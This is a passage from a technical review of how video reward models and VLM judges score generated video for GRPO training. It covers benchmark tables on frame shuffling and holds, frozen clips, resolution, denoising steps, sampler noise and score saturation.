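IsoVRBench, the benchmark by Li, He and colleagues, tests longer interruptions on videos made by a more recent generator. Frame Hold leaves 8 to 12 pictures and keeps each on screen for about half a second on average, while Temporal Shuffle rearranges six segments of about 0.8 seconds each. In the clips chosen for shuffling, the average difference between sampled frames is at least 18.3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, compared with about 12 for a typical clip.

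The table shows how often each evaluator scored the original higher, first counting ties as wrong and then excluding them. Li, He and colleagues used the motion score for models with separate heads. They did not compute the second figure for the two general judges, which tie on fewer than 1% of pairs.

| Evaluator | Frames | Shuffle, ties wrong | Shuffle, decided | Hold, ties wrong | Hold, decided |
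|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 10 | 60.8% | 61.0% | 71.6% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8 | 58.9% | – | 64.7% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8 | 57.1% | – | 60.8% | – |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 48 | 54.2% | 57.9% | 34.9% | 39.9% |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 8 | 52.6% | 53.1% | 54.3% | 54.6% |
| VideoScore v1 | 48 | 49.5% | 55.6% | 39.8% | 48.8% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 8 | 47.7% | 48.5% | 49.5% | 51.8% |
| PickScore | 6 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
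| VideoScore2 | 10 | 38.2% | 54.0% | 35.9% | 54.3% |
| VisionReward | 24 | 27.7% | 47.4% | 31.7% | 56.9% |
| LiFT | 8 | 11.9% | 43.0% | 8.9% | 43.4% |
| People | all | 100% | – | 93% | – |

VideoReward is the best reward model on both tests, but it still scores the shuffled clip higher in nearly four out of ten pairs. Some of the very low figures reflect ties. VisionReward, for example, gets 27.7% on Temporal Shuffle because it ties on about 42% of the pairs and is close to chance on the rest. On Frame Hold, by contrast, VideoScore v1.1 scores the stuttering version higher in about 60% of the pairs it doesn't tie, even though it receives more than half of each clip's frames.

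The two general judges do better than most of the reward models, so training on human preferences does not cause the weakness. Both judges are poor at spotting frames in the wrong order, though they are good at spotting worse pictures. When the worse clip came from a smaller generator given the same prompt, GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 85.5% of pairs and Qwen3-VL-8B in 82.6%.

General vision-language models have the same weakness when recognising emotions in videos of facial expressions, a task unrelated to scoring generated video. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) found that shuffling the frames barely changed Qwen3-VL's score on one dataset (0.5511 to 0.5538). The paper calls this definitive evidence that the model treats a video as an unordered "bag of frames", which is too strong because a model might identify many emotions from a single good frame.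 Specialised video models were much less accurate on the shuffled clips, which suggests that frame order carries useful information, although some of their loss may be due to unfamiliar input.

### From 4 to 48 frames

To find out whether the models had received too few frames, Li, He and colleagues tested all eleven on the same 2,000 pairs with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 48 frames per clip. But VideoReward ran out of GPU memory above 32 frames, and LiFT and VideoScore2 stopped working properly above 16.

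When the number of frames increased from four to the most each model could take, average accuracy rose by 4.4 points on Frame Hold and 1.5 points on Temporal Shuffle. Both averages overstate the gain for a typical model. On Temporal Shuffle, VideoReward's accuracy rose by 16.9 points, from 49.2% to 66.1%, which accounts for essentially the whole average gain. The other ten models showed almost no change on average, though GPT-4.1 lost 6.6 points and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 6.1.

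On Frame Hold, VideoReward improved from 57.7% with four frames to 82.3% with 32. GPT-4.1 gained up to 18.9 points and Qwen3-VL-8B up to 16.2. Extra frames help here because they make repeated pictures unavoidable. If a stuttering clip contains only 8 different pictures, four samples spread across it may all be different, just as they would be in a smooth clip. Ten samples must include at least two repeats, and 32 must include at least 24. A model can then detect the fault from identical consecutive frames, without having to work out how the scene should move.

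Li, He and colleagues suggest that shuffling is harder to detect because a model has to relate frames that are far apart in time. This explains the difficulty well when the model receives four or eight frames. With 48, however, each segment supplies about eight frames, and sudden jumps appear between neighbouring frames where segments meet. A model could find these jumps by comparing each frame with the next, without working out the correct order, so it is more surprising that most models fail with 48 frames than that they fail with four.

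VideoReward's improvement also suggests that the frame rate used in a reward model's training isn't always the best one to run it at. VideoReward detected both faults best at more than six frames per second, three times its training rate. Its scores for ordinary generated videos may not improve too, since VideoScore2's scores for such videos got worse.

### A frozen copy against the original

Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025), in *DenseDPO*, ran a simpler test on more clips. They took 10,000 generated videos, each 121 frames and about five seconds long, and made still copies by repeating a single frame throughout. They repeated the test with four different frames to check whether the choice of frame mattered.

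VisionReward scored the still copy higher than the original in 68% to 71% of cases, and VideoReward did so in 18% to 20%. The originals came from prompts that Wu, Kag and colleagues had selected for challenging movement, such as skateboard jumps and acrobatics, so a still copy usually loses the action that the prompt describes.

Wu, Kag and colleagues trace VisionReward's preference for stillness to the human choices it was trained on. Current generators produce clean pictures more easily when little moves, and fast movement often comes with distorted limbs or flicker. A rater choosing between two independently generated clips often picks the slower one because it has fewer faults. A model trained on many such choices can learn to reward stillness itself.

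This is compatible with the 96% of votes against hold-2. Those raters compared two clips made from the same frames, so the stuttering clip lost movement without gaining cleaner images. In ordinary preference data, stillness and clean images occur together, so the label doesn't show which one the rater wanted.

VisionReward's preference for still clips could come from the weights it gives to yes/no answers. *VisionReward* (2024) reports that these weights are set by a regression on human choices and that negative weights are reset to zero, so movement can never directly lower a clip's score. But if the regression gives the questions about movement little or no positive weight, a still clip loses little or nothing on them and can score well on those about smoothness and stability. Wu, Kag and colleagues point to results from the same paper showing that human preference correlates negatively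 with the amount of object movement and positively with smoothness. They call their analysis preliminary, and they did not test the explanation directly by refitting the weights on pairs with equal motion.

### Missing information or a learned preference

An evaluator that cannot distinguish two clips will choose correctly about half the time. Accuracy near 50% therefore suggests that information about motion is missing from the input or from the model's internal features, while accuracy far below 50% suggests that the model detects a difference but favors the wrong clip.

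Missing input fully explains the failure when sampling makes two clips identical. It also explains part of the failure on Frame Hold, where VideoReward with four frames is not far above chance. But it can't explain why VideoScore v1.1, which receives 48 frames, leans towards the stuttering clip, or why VideoReward makes errors on Temporal Shuffle. Li, He and colleagues trained two models of the same design on pairs made with these interventions, still at two frames per second. The models reached 84.9% and 89.5% on clips from new prompts, so ten frames evidently contain enough information to detect most shuffles.

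Li, Gao and colleagues looked for motion in a model's features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the numbers inside a network. They took the features just before the final scores in their own reward model, which builds on Qwen3-VL-32B. For each source video, they trained the probe on all the others and tested whether it could separate the original from an altered copy. It was right in 96.2% of cases for frozen clips, but in only 52.9% for both hold-2 and hold-4, with a 95% interval from 46.6% to 59.1%. Further training of the model on pairs from the ladder didn't help with mild holds either. The share of cases in which the model scored the original higher than the altered copy rose from 57% to 73% for frozen clips, but stayed at 47% for hold-2.

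The probe gives some support to the view that the features discard mild changes in motion, but its task is harder than a reward's. It must separate originals from held copies with one rule for all videos, even though the clips differ far more in content than in timing. A reward only has to score each original above its own copy. If hold-2 lowered every clip's score by a small, consistent amount, the reward would rank every pair correctly, but a single threshold for all clips would still sort them little better than chance. A probe on the difference between the two clips' features would be a fairer test. Li, Gao and colleagues caution that their result does not prove that the information is absent. Detection of hold-2 rose to 100% in a version that also received the differences between frames as a separate input.

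VideoReward's motion-quality head scored hold-2 above the original in 89% of cases, which is too consistent for guessing, so missing information alone can't explain the result. The guidelines for its annotators may have encouraged this preference. According to *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, annotators judged motion by six criteria. One told them to mark down still scenes, but others concerned stability between frames, physical plausibility and clean edges around moving objects, all of which a frozen clip satisfies automatically. Each training pair also came from two different generators, so training never included comparisons between a clip and a slower copy of itself.

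### Opposite results for VideoReward

VideoReward's motion-quality head ranks last among the evaluators on the motion ladder but first among the reward models on Frame Hold. Two of the tests also give opposite results for its overall score on frozen clips.

| Clips | What is wrong with the timing | VideoReward score used | Original scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, 32 frames | Hold-2 | Motion quality | 11% |
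| Edited, 32 frames | Frozen | Motion quality | 7% |
| Edited, 32 frames | Frozen | Overall | 43% |
| Generated, 81 frames | 8 to 12 frames held | Motion quality | 72% |
| Generated, 121 frames | Frozen | Overall | 80–82% |

Part of the difference comes from how long the holds last. Frame Hold's half-second holds are about as long as the gaps between VideoReward's samples, so VideoReward receives repeated frames or very uneven steps. A hold-2 copy shows each picture for only two frames, or an eighth of a second at 16 frames per second, so each frame VideoReward receives is at most one frame out of place.

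Severity can't explain the results for frozen clips, because both tests apply the same fault to different clips. At 16 frames per second, a 32-frame edit lasts two seconds, while VideoReward was trained on clips of three to six seconds. The eight editing methods date from 2023 and 2024 and adapt Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to video. According to Sun and colleagues, these methods struggle to keep frames consistent when the motion is complex. Freezing such a clip removes flicker as well as movement, so a model trained to reward stability may score the frozen clip higher. The prompts probably matter too. A frozen clip of an acrobat doesn't match a prompt about acrobatics, which should lower the text-alignment part of the overall score, whereas an instruction to change the colour of a coat doesn't involve movement.

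The human votes don't show whether VideoReward is wrong about these clips, because none of the pairs included a frozen clip and most of the source videos came from elsewhere. Of the 30 source videos in the human study, 20 came from a newer, internal editing model and 10 from VE-Bench. People very probably prefer a moving edit to a still picture in most cases, but they might be less certain when the moving edit flickers badly.

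Less flicker doesn't explain the hold-2 result either. When sampled at two frames per second, a hold-2 copy at any normal playback speed should give VideoReward no repeated frames, so it shouldn't look much steadier than the original. Yet the average motion score rises from −0.65 for the original to −0.33 for both hold-2 and hold-4. If the score simply increased as movement decreased, it would rise gradually along the ladder. Li, Gao and colleagues kept clip length and encoding the same, which rules out the most obvious technical causes, so the jump remains unexplained.

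Swapping the clips between the two tests would separate these possibilities. If VideoReward's motion-quality head still preferred hold-2 copies of IsoVRBench's 81-frame clips, the short, flickering edits could not be the cause. If it scored the originals higher instead, its result on the ladder would reflect old editing models more than the videos that current generators produce in training.

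## Resolution, denoising steps and other rendering choices

Before a team scores rollouts, it has to choose their frame size, length and number of denoising steps, and the compute required heavily influences these choices. According to the *LongCat-Video Technical Report*, its generator takes 341.5 seconds at 480p and 1,429.5 seconds at 720p to produce 93 frames with 50 steps on one H800 GPU. With 16 steps, the 480p clip should take about 110 seconds. Rollouts are therefore often smaller or rougher than the videos users get, and training on them works only if a better rollout also means a better final video.

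### Two places where detail disappears

Resolution first affects the score when the generator renders the clip. In Wan's design, a latent cell covers 8 × 8 pixels whatever the frame size. A face that fills a tenth of the frame's width is about 10 cells wide in an 832-pixel frame and 16 cells wide in a 1,280-pixel frame. With fewer cells for the eyes and teeth, the generator is more likely to get them wrong. A clip rendered at low resolution is therefore a different video, with faults that a larger rendering may not share.

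The evaluator then shrinks the frames to its pixel budget, which can remove defects that are visible in the file. Li, He and colleagues trained a generator on rollouts of 704 × 1280 pixels. If their reward models kept the pixel budget from their own training, each side shrank to about 47% of its length. A repeating pattern needs at least two pixels per cycle to stay visible, so a shimmer in cloth or brickwork that repeats every four pixels or less would disappear. Rendering at 352 × 640 would have given the evaluator about as many pixels for much less computation, but the generator would have learned from smaller videos.

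### Three tests of resolution

Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models*, measured how shrinking videos or dropping some of their frames changed their scores on VBench, a widely used suite of 16 automatic measures for generated video. They tested 1,024 real videos from the stock-footage site Pexels on three of the measures: overall consistency (how well the video matches its text), aesthetic quality, and imaging quality (which covers blur, noise and distortion). Halving the spatial resolution changed the scores more than keeping only every fourth frame.

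VBench's aesthetic and imaging quality scores are averages over frames, so keeping a quarter of the frames barely changes them. Dropping frames would probably have more effect on VBench's measures of flicker, smoothness and amount of motion, but the test did not include these, so the result doesn't mean that VBench as a whole is more sensitive to resolution than to frame rate. Some of the change from shrinking is also correct, since a smaller video has lost sharpness. Kwon and colleagues report the average size of the changes, which doesn't show whether every score fell equally or the ranking of the videos changed.

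Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported more reassuring results in *VC-Bench*, a benchmark that uses nine measures to score generators that fill the gap between two existing clips. They generated videos at 640 × 320, 960 × 432 and 1024 × 576 pixels, and only the aesthetic score differed significantly between the three sizes (F = 6.18, p = 0.020). For the other eight measures, p was above 0.17, which they interpret as strong robustness.

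The test is too small to support that. F compares the variation between resolutions with the variation within each one, and the published values fit a test on just 12 scores per measure, perhaps from four generators at three sizes. In such a test, the share of the total variation that resolution accounts for is

$$\frac{2F}{2F+9}$$

and F must exceed 4.26 to be significant at the 5% level, which corresponds to a share of 49%. For imaging quality, F was 2.13, so resolution accounted for 32% of the variation and the result still counts as "no significant difference".

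The one positive result is also uncertain. If resolution had no effect on any of the nine measures, and the measures were independent, there would be a 17% chance of at least one p-value of 0.020 or lower. But aesthetic and imaging quality have the two highest F values, and both also changed when Kwon and colleagues shrank real videos. The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. However, they test different things. Yin and colleagues generated new videos at each size, so a higher score may only mean that the generator made a better video.

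Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VEFX-Bench*, varied the evaluator's pixel budget instead. While developing a reward model for edited video, they compared budgets of about 154,000, 400,000, 450,000 and 920,000 pixels per frame. They chose 400,000 because smaller frames lost subtle local edits and larger ones needed more compute without clear gains. They describe the differences only in words, so it is hard to tell how much less accurate the evaluator was at the smallest budget.

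Their exact limit is 399,360 pixels, or one frame of 480 × 832. VideoReward's budget is about half that, which puts it in the untested gap between 154,000 and 400,000. VideoReward may not need the larger budget, since judging an edit often depends on one small region, whereas faults in a generated clip can appear anywhere and at any size. Even the larger budget keeps less than 5% of the pixels in a 3840 × 2160 frame, so a logo 40 pixels wide shrinks to about 9. In the dataset of Gao and colleagues, 21.4% of the videos are that size.

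### Fewer denoising steps

Each Reduced Steps pair in IsoVRBench contains a 50-step clip and an 8-step clip generated from the same prompt and random seed. The table shows how often each evaluator scored the 50-step clip higher.

| Evaluator | Ties count as wrong | Decided pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| VisionReward | 80.0% | 83.4% |
| VideoScore v1 | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| VideoReward | 78.5% | 78.7% |
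| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 77.4% | 77.6% |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 76.8% | 77.4% |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 70.2% | 71.8% |
| PickScore | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| VideoScore2 | 47.6% | 67.0% |
| LiFT | 22.8% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.5% | – |
| People | 84% | – |

Most of these evaluators are much better at this than at detecting frames in the wrong order. The best score so close to the human figure that the 45 pairs people rated are too few to show a difference.

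Li, He and colleagues also made a milder version with 16 steps. Accuracy on decided pairs ranged from 53.8% to 69.2% at 16 steps, compared with 48.0% to 83.4% at 8 steps. Eight of the nine reward models did better on the 8-step clips, by 7.4 to 14.2 points, while LiFT fell from 53.8% to 48.0%. PickScore improved least of the eight, possibly because some of the extra damage was in the motion, which it can't assess from single frames. The human check covered only the 8-step clips, so the low accuracy at 16 steps may mean that the evaluators miss visible damage, or that there is often little damage to see.

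The important question for GRPO is whether the same seed gives the best clip at both 16 and 50 steps. The IsoVRBench pairs don't test this, because each pair uses a single seed. A team could test it by generating clips from the same eight seeds per prompt at both settings and comparing the two rankings.

Kwon and colleagues scored previews of unfinished videos and found that the final text-alignment score was largely predictable after about 10 of 50 steps. This gives some reason to expect the ranking for text alignment to hold with fewer steps, but previewing a video after 10 of 50 small steps is different from generating the whole video in 10 large ones. In *DisCa*, a study of faster video generation, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) cut HunyuanVideo from 50 steps to 10. The generator's VBench semantic score, which combines nine measures of how well videos follow their prompts, fell from 73.5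 to 57.6. Its quality score, which combines the other seven measures, fell only from 81.5 to 75.8.

Zou, Li and colleagues think the quality score reacts far too weakly to serious faults. They tested PAB, which saves time by reusing some of the network's calculations from earlier steps. At high speed, PAB's example videos were completely blurred or had collapsed, but the researchers reported that its quality score fell by just 6.3% (their table gives a score of 76.1, a loss of 6.6%). A slower setting of PAB, which reuses less, scored even lower, at 73.1. Four of the seven quality measures concern consistency, flicker or smoothness, and blur can raise a clip's score on all four by making neighbouring frames more alike.

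The 6.3% drop is weaker evidence against the composite score than it seems. PAB scored 76.1, well behind the 81.1 to 81.9 of Zou, Li and colleagues' own method, which they consider nearly lossless. Their comparison also sets a few example videos against an average over the whole benchmark, and PAB's typical output may have been better than the examples. Still, the case shows that a small percentage drop in a composite score can hide a severe loss of quality, which matters for anyone who accepts faster rollouts because the score fell by only a few percent.

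### Noise from the sampler

Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, show that the standard way of adding fresh noise during GRPO sampling leaves too much of it in the latents. At time $t$, the latents should contain noise with weight $t$, and a step of length $\Delta t$ should reduce this to $t-\Delta t$. The sampler removes some extra old noise to make room for new noise of strength $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$, but the total after the step is

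$$\sqrt{\left(t-\Delta t-\frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta t}{2t}\right)^2+\sigma_t^2\Delta t}$$

which is always larger than $t-\Delta t$ when $\sigma_t$ is above zero.

Suppose $t=0.5$ and $\sigma_t^2=0.49$. With 50 equal steps, the noise level after the next step should be 0.480 but is 0.4805. With 10 steps, it should be 0.400 but is about 0.415. Using 10 steps instead of 50 makes the problem worse, because the error per step is roughly 30 times as large and there are only one-fifth as many steps. The excess noise builds up and appears as grain in the finished picture that the evaluator receives.

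Wang and Yu's sampler gives the old noise a weight of $(t-\Delta t)\cos(\eta\pi/2)$ and the new noise a weight of $(t-\Delta t)\sin(\eta\pi/2)$, where $\eta$ sets the amount of randomness. The squared weights sum to $(t-\Delta t)^2$, so the noise level is correct at every step. In training, rewards for appearance and human preference rose faster and ended higher than with the standard sampler. Rewards based on counting objects or reading text rose faster but ended at about the same level, as expected if grain spoils a picture's appearance long before it hides an object. The higher final scores don't prove that grain had distorted the rankings, because clean pictures would score higher even if grain had never changed the order within each group.

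Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRECISE*, confirm the excess noise but find a different bias in Wang and Yu's sampler. At each step, that sampler rebuilds the latents from an average of the clean pictures that are still possible. These averages vary less than the pictures themselves, so the outputs have too little variety. Zou, Huang and colleagues' own sampler matched the best results of earlier samplers in 13.1% to 53.2% less training time.

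Both papers tested their samplers on image generation, so the size of the effect on video rewards is unknown. Grain probably doesn't affect all rollouts in a group equally, because it is easier to see on a clear sky than on gravel. In a video it may also flicker, which could lower a motion reward even when the underlying motion is good. LongCat's single noisy step reduces the risk, and the team also capped the noise strength at 0.45 because it otherwise becomes too large near $t=1$.

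### Compression, aspect ratio and clip length

None of these studies varied compression on its own, though it could plausibly affect rewards. Video files save space mainly by storing the differences between frames, so at a fixed file size, a clip with more movement loses more detail than a still one. An evaluator that penalises blur would then favour the still clip, and this error would not cancel out within a group. Passing frames to the evaluator without compressing them first avoids the problem during training.

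Aspect ratio matters most for scorers that use CLIP's standard square crop. For a portrait video of 1080 × 1920 pixels, the crop discards 44% of the height, which can include the head of a standing person. The rollouts in a group all lose the same parts of the frame, so the comparison between them is fair, but mistakes in those parts don't lower the generator's reward. VC-Bench's resolution test can't isolate the effect of aspect ratio, because each of its three frame sizes has a different one.

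Yin and colleagues didn't test clip length either. All their generators made five-second clips, and they assumed that longer clips would score lower. That is likely if quality declines towards the end, but if an evaluator takes a fixed number of frames, the frames are further apart in a longer clip, which can also change the score.

### Training on one video, releasing another

Rollouts can differ greatly from the final video, as they do for the LongCat generator. The team trained it with GRPO on 93-frame clips at 480p and 720p. To produce a finished 720p video at 30 frames per second, the system first generates a 480p version at 15 frames per second. It then enlarges this version, interpolates the missing frames, adds noise, and runs five more denoising steps with a separately trained refiner.

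The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* says the refiner sharpens textures and can correct local distortions. During GRPO, the reward may therefore penalise faults that the refiner would have fixed. The rewards also did not cover errors the refiner introduced, including any in the frames it adds to double the frame rate.

This is difficult to check rollout by rollout. A larger frame needs a larger array of starting noise, so a small rollout has no exact counterpart at the release size. A team can instead compare successive versions of the generator. Li, He and colleagues trained on rollouts with 30 denoising steps, but after every 50 training steps they generated videos for 512 new prompts with 50 denoising steps. A team could make such videos at the full release settings and have people compare those from two versions of the generator. If viewers see no improvement while the reward on rollouts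 keeps rising, the team should check the rendering settings as well as the evaluator.

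## Saturation: when scores stop separating videos

GRPO learns from score differences between rollouts for the same prompt, so it has little to learn from once those scores converge. The evaluator's scale may have too few steps, so that different videos get exactly the same score. The evaluator may also compress its scores into a narrow band, often near the top, where noise can reverse the small gaps that remain. Or the rollouts may really have become alike, in which case people can't tell them apart either and the evaluator isn't the cause.

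Each cause needs a different remedy, and two checks help to tell them apart. If a finer readout removes most of the ties and orders the videos correctly, the scale was too coarse. If people see clear differences between clips with nearly equal scores, the problem is in the evaluator. If people see no clear differences, the generator needs more varied rollouts or harder prompts.

### Too few steps on the scale

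On IsoVRBench, LiFT ties on 61% of pairs, VideoScore2 on 27% and VisionReward on 21%, although people can tell the videos apart in nearly every pair. LiFT ties so often because it produced only ten distinct scores across all the clips. VideoScore2's ties are more surprising, because it multiplies each digit by a probability, which gives its scores decimals. It probably ties because it writes its analysis before scoring. If the analysis already implies a 4, the probability of that digit is almost exactly 1 and the decimals add no information.

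General judges tie just as often if they write their score as a digit. Li, He and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B tied on 47% to 54% of 200 pairs, and GPT-4.1 on 17% to 20% of 60 pairs. When asked for a number between 0 and 1 with two decimals, Qwen3-VL used only nine different values and still tied on 54% of pairs. Scoring by the expected digit reduced ties to below 1% of pairs for both judges, but it didn't make them better at detecting frames in the wrong order, since a finer readout can't supply information that the model never extracted from the video.

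A long input can also saturate an evaluator. When Li, He and colleagues gave LiFT more than 16 frames, the frames pushed the prompt out of the model's context, and every clip got the top score.

### Scores in a narrow band

In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the readout (how the score is taken from the model) from the effect of the instructions. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B rate 240 videos from 1 to 5, with and without a rubric (a written list of criteria with weights and scoring tips). For the rating, they used either the number the model wrote or an expected value calculated from the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5. They also tested each version on 240 pairs with human labels.

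| Rubric | Readout | Mean score | Standard deviation | Pairs without a tie | Accuracy on those pairs | Average gap on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Written number | 4.75 | 0.203 | 58 | 93.1% | 0.338 |
| No | Token probabilities | 4.19 | 0.258 | 239 | 79.5% | 0.168 |
| Yes | Written number | 4.65 | 0.275 | 76 | 73.7% | 0.425 |
| Yes | Token probabilities | 4.42 | 0.471 | 240 | 75.4% | 0.216 |

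People gave the videos an average of about 3.65, so the model is too generous in all four versions.

The readout made by far the larger difference. Without a rubric, written numbers ordered 54 pairs correctly and 4 wrongly, while token probabilities ordered 190 correctly and 49 wrongly. If both readouts agreed on the 58 pairs that the written numbers decided, the token probabilities ordered 136 of the other 181 correctly, or 75%. The model could therefore tell many of these videos apart even when its written scores did not separate them.

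The evidence for the rubric is weaker. With token probabilities, the rubric increased the standard deviation by 83%, which Tang and colleagues present as a remedy for collapsed scores, but accuracy on pairs fell from 79.5% to 75.4%. That drop is only nine pairs and may be chance, but accuracy certainly did not improve. The average score gap within a pair grew by only 29%, so most of the extra spread must come from differences between pairs, such as their prompts or which of the test's 16 kinds of quality they cover. GRPO compares rollouts only within the same prompt, so it can't use this extra spread.

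The rubric also made the scores noisier in absolute terms. Tang and colleagues scored 48 videos using three equivalent wordings of the instruction, and the standard deviation of a video's score across the wordings averaged 0.046 without the rubric and 0.094 with it. As a fraction of the overall spread of scores, the noise stayed about the same (0.18 without the rubric and 0.20 with it).

A rubric had the opposite effect on Gemini-3.1-Pro. On a larger test set of about 1,000 videos, the standard deviation of its scores fell from 1.500 to 1.158, while their linear correlation with human ratings rose from 0.490 to 0.593. A judge's scores can therefore become more accurate as their spread narrows, so a wide spread alone is a poor measure of quality. Q-Scorer had the broadest distribution of the six existing reward models that Tang and colleagues compared, but its average rank correlation with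 human ratings was 0.354, below the 0.427 of VideoScore2, many of whose scores bunch near the top.

Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the task brought a more convincing improvement. In a first stage, Tang and colleagues had Gemini draft rubrics and kept those that reproduced a human preference, then used them to train the model as a scorer. In a second stage, the model also learned to write its own rubric from the prompt before seeing the video. Throughout, a separate loss compared the gap between two videos' scores with the gap between their human ratings:

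$$L_{\text{cal}}=\frac{1}{4}\,\big|\,(S_w-S_l)-\Delta_{\text{human}}\,\big|$$

where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the scores of the preferred and the other video, and 4 is the width of the scale. The loss penalises gaps that are too large as well as gaps that are too small. Training used only 480 pairs, 30 for each kind of quality. The standard deviation rose from 0.457 to 1.332 and the correlation with human ratings from 0.240 to 0.505, while variation between wordings fell from 0.206 to 0.085 of the spread. Here the scores spread out because the model distinguished the videos better.

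The trained model, RewardVerse, was less accurate than VideoReward on the visual-quality part of VideoGen-RewardBench. Excluding ties, it judged 66.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 75.6% for VideoReward, whose training data came from the same source as the benchmark. When used as a reward for Wan2.2, RewardVerse raised VBench's imaging quality score from 0.640 to 0.653, while VideoReward raised it to 0.648. That difference is too small to show which reward trains a better generator.

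### Continuous outputs that collapse

A reward model with a continuous output can still give many videos the same score. Lian and colleagues trained reward models on the same vision-language model with four different readouts, then tested them on scoring how well videos matched their prompts. Two readouts with continuous outputs, a scalar head on the last token and the probability of "yes", gave scores that fell on only a few values.

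On videos like those in training, these two models still reached 72.4% and 71.6% accuracy. On videos from other generators, including Wan2.2, Veo 3 and Seedance 1.0, they fell to 31.9% and 31.4%. Accuracy this far below 50% makes sense only if ties count as wrong, which also explains why LiFT scored 1.75% on one of these tests. A team that tested such a model only on videos from its original generator could miss the drop until the generator changed.

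Lian and colleagues avoided the collapse with a readout that gathers features from several layers of the network rather than only the last. Its accuracy on other generators was 60.3%, only slightly better than the 58.4% of a design with marker tokens like VideoReward's. GRPO needs distinct scores, but this readout still put about four in ten pairs in the wrong order. The collapse also depends on the underlying model. With Qwen2-VL-2B, the "yes" readout did not collapse and reached 55.3%.

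### CLIP-style scores on current generators

Saturation is harder to recognise in CLIP-style scorers because their scores almost never tie. PickScore also still separates strong generators from weak ones. On IsoVRBench, it scored clips from the larger Wan2.2 model higher than those from the five-billion-parameter version in 89.6% of pairs.

Smaller improvements barely change some scores of this type. VBench calculates overall consistency with ViCLIP, a video version of CLIP that compares a video with its prompt. Li, Liang and colleagues tested Wan2.1-1.3B and five versions of it trained with different rewards. Overall consistency stayed between 23.61 and 23.76 across all six, while VBench's overall semantic score ranged from 65.3 to 68.2. When Lian and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo to follow prompts better, its semantic score rose from 0.733 to 0.754, but its overall consistency fell from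 0.270 to 0.268. Appearance style, which VBench measures by applying CLIP to single frames, also fell, from 0.202 to 0.198.

This could be saturation, but the narrow range alone doesn't prove it. Cosines between videos and text normally fall within a small part of the possible range, and the original 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 scores 25.08, well above the smaller versions, so the measure can detect a large difference between generators. It misses improvements from post-training if people find that the post-trained models' clips match the prompt better than other clips with the same score.

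The evidence from image generation is somewhat stronger. In the comparison by Ma, Shui and colleagues, plain CLIP did worse on the newer HPSv3 pairs (48.6%) than on the older ImageReward pairs (57.1%). That would be expected if newer images differ in ways that CLIP doesn't measure, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and annotators. A direct test for video would have to score successive generators on the same prompts and compare each scorer's accuracy with people's.

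### Rollouts that are alike

Some groups have similar scores because the training method makes their videos similar. LongCat's four rollouts for a prompt differ only in the noise added at a single step, so the evaluator has to be sensitive enough to detect what may be small differences. LongCat uses a stronger noise schedule to make the rollouts more diverse.

Scores can cluster even before training starts. *Expand and Prune* (2025), a study of GRPO for generative models, sampled groups from the starting model and found that a large share of rewards lay close to the group mean. Picking a random subset of the rollouts did not increase the spread. Picking the highest- and lowest-scoring rollouts would increase it, but if the scores differ mainly because of noise, this would select the videos with the largest scoring errors.

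Rollouts don't necessarily become more alike as training continues. Li, He and colleagues trained Wan2.2-5B with three reward models and measured diversity with VBench-2.0, which compares 20 clips for each prompt. The diversity score rose from 47.6 before training to between 60.9 and 81.0 afterwards. Each generator's score rests on only ten results, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but there is no sign that the generators' videos had become more alike.

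### A full update from a tenth of a point

Suppose a group has eight rollouts, of which seven score 4.2 and one scores 4.3. The mean is 4.2125. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) defines the standard deviation by averaging the squared differences from the mean over all $G$ rollouts, which gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(0.0125)^2+(0.0875)^2}{8}}\approx 0.0331$$

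The seven lower rollouts each get an advantage of −0.0125/0.0331, or about −0.38, and the highest gets 0.0875/0.0331, or about +2.65. If the highest rollout had scored 5.2, a full point above the others, the mean would be 4.325 and the standard deviation would be 0.331, but the advantages would be the same.

In general, if one rollout scores $\Delta$ above the other $G-1$, then $\Delta$ cancels:

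$$A_{\text{top}}=\frac{\Delta(G-1)/G}{\Delta\sqrt{G-1}/G}=\sqrt{G-1},\qquad A_{\text{rest}}=-\frac{1}{\sqrt{G-1}}$$

The highest rollout gets an advantage of 1.73 in a group of four and 3.87 in a group of 16, so a single outlier has more influence in a larger group. The squared advantages in a group always add up to $G$, so a group whose scores differ only by noise has as much total weight as one with clear differences in quality.

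The exception is a complete tie. The standard deviation is then zero and the formula is undefined, so implementations set all advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains for language models. Many also add a small constant to the denominator, but it has little effect unless the spread is almost as small as the constant. The update therefore jumps from zero to nearly full size as soon as the scores differ slightly.

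So an expected digit that breaks a complete tie at random does more harm than the tie, because it causes a full update in a random direction. The finer readout is better only if it orders the tied videos correctly more often than not, as it seems to have done in the RewardVerse test. The fraction of groups with any spread doesn't measure whether that order is correct. *SCOPE-RL* uses this fraction to find prompts that provide a training signal, which works when an answer is either right or wrong, but with a continuous video score it would be close to 100% even if every difference were noise.

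Purely random errors should partly cancel out over many groups, so a consistent bias is more dangerous. If an evaluator gives warm colours an extra 0.02 points, the bias hardly matters while rollouts differ in quality by half a point. Once the generator no longer produces large faults, the bias can decide the order in group after group, and each of these groups produces a full update. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on image generation, calls this an "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking to it.

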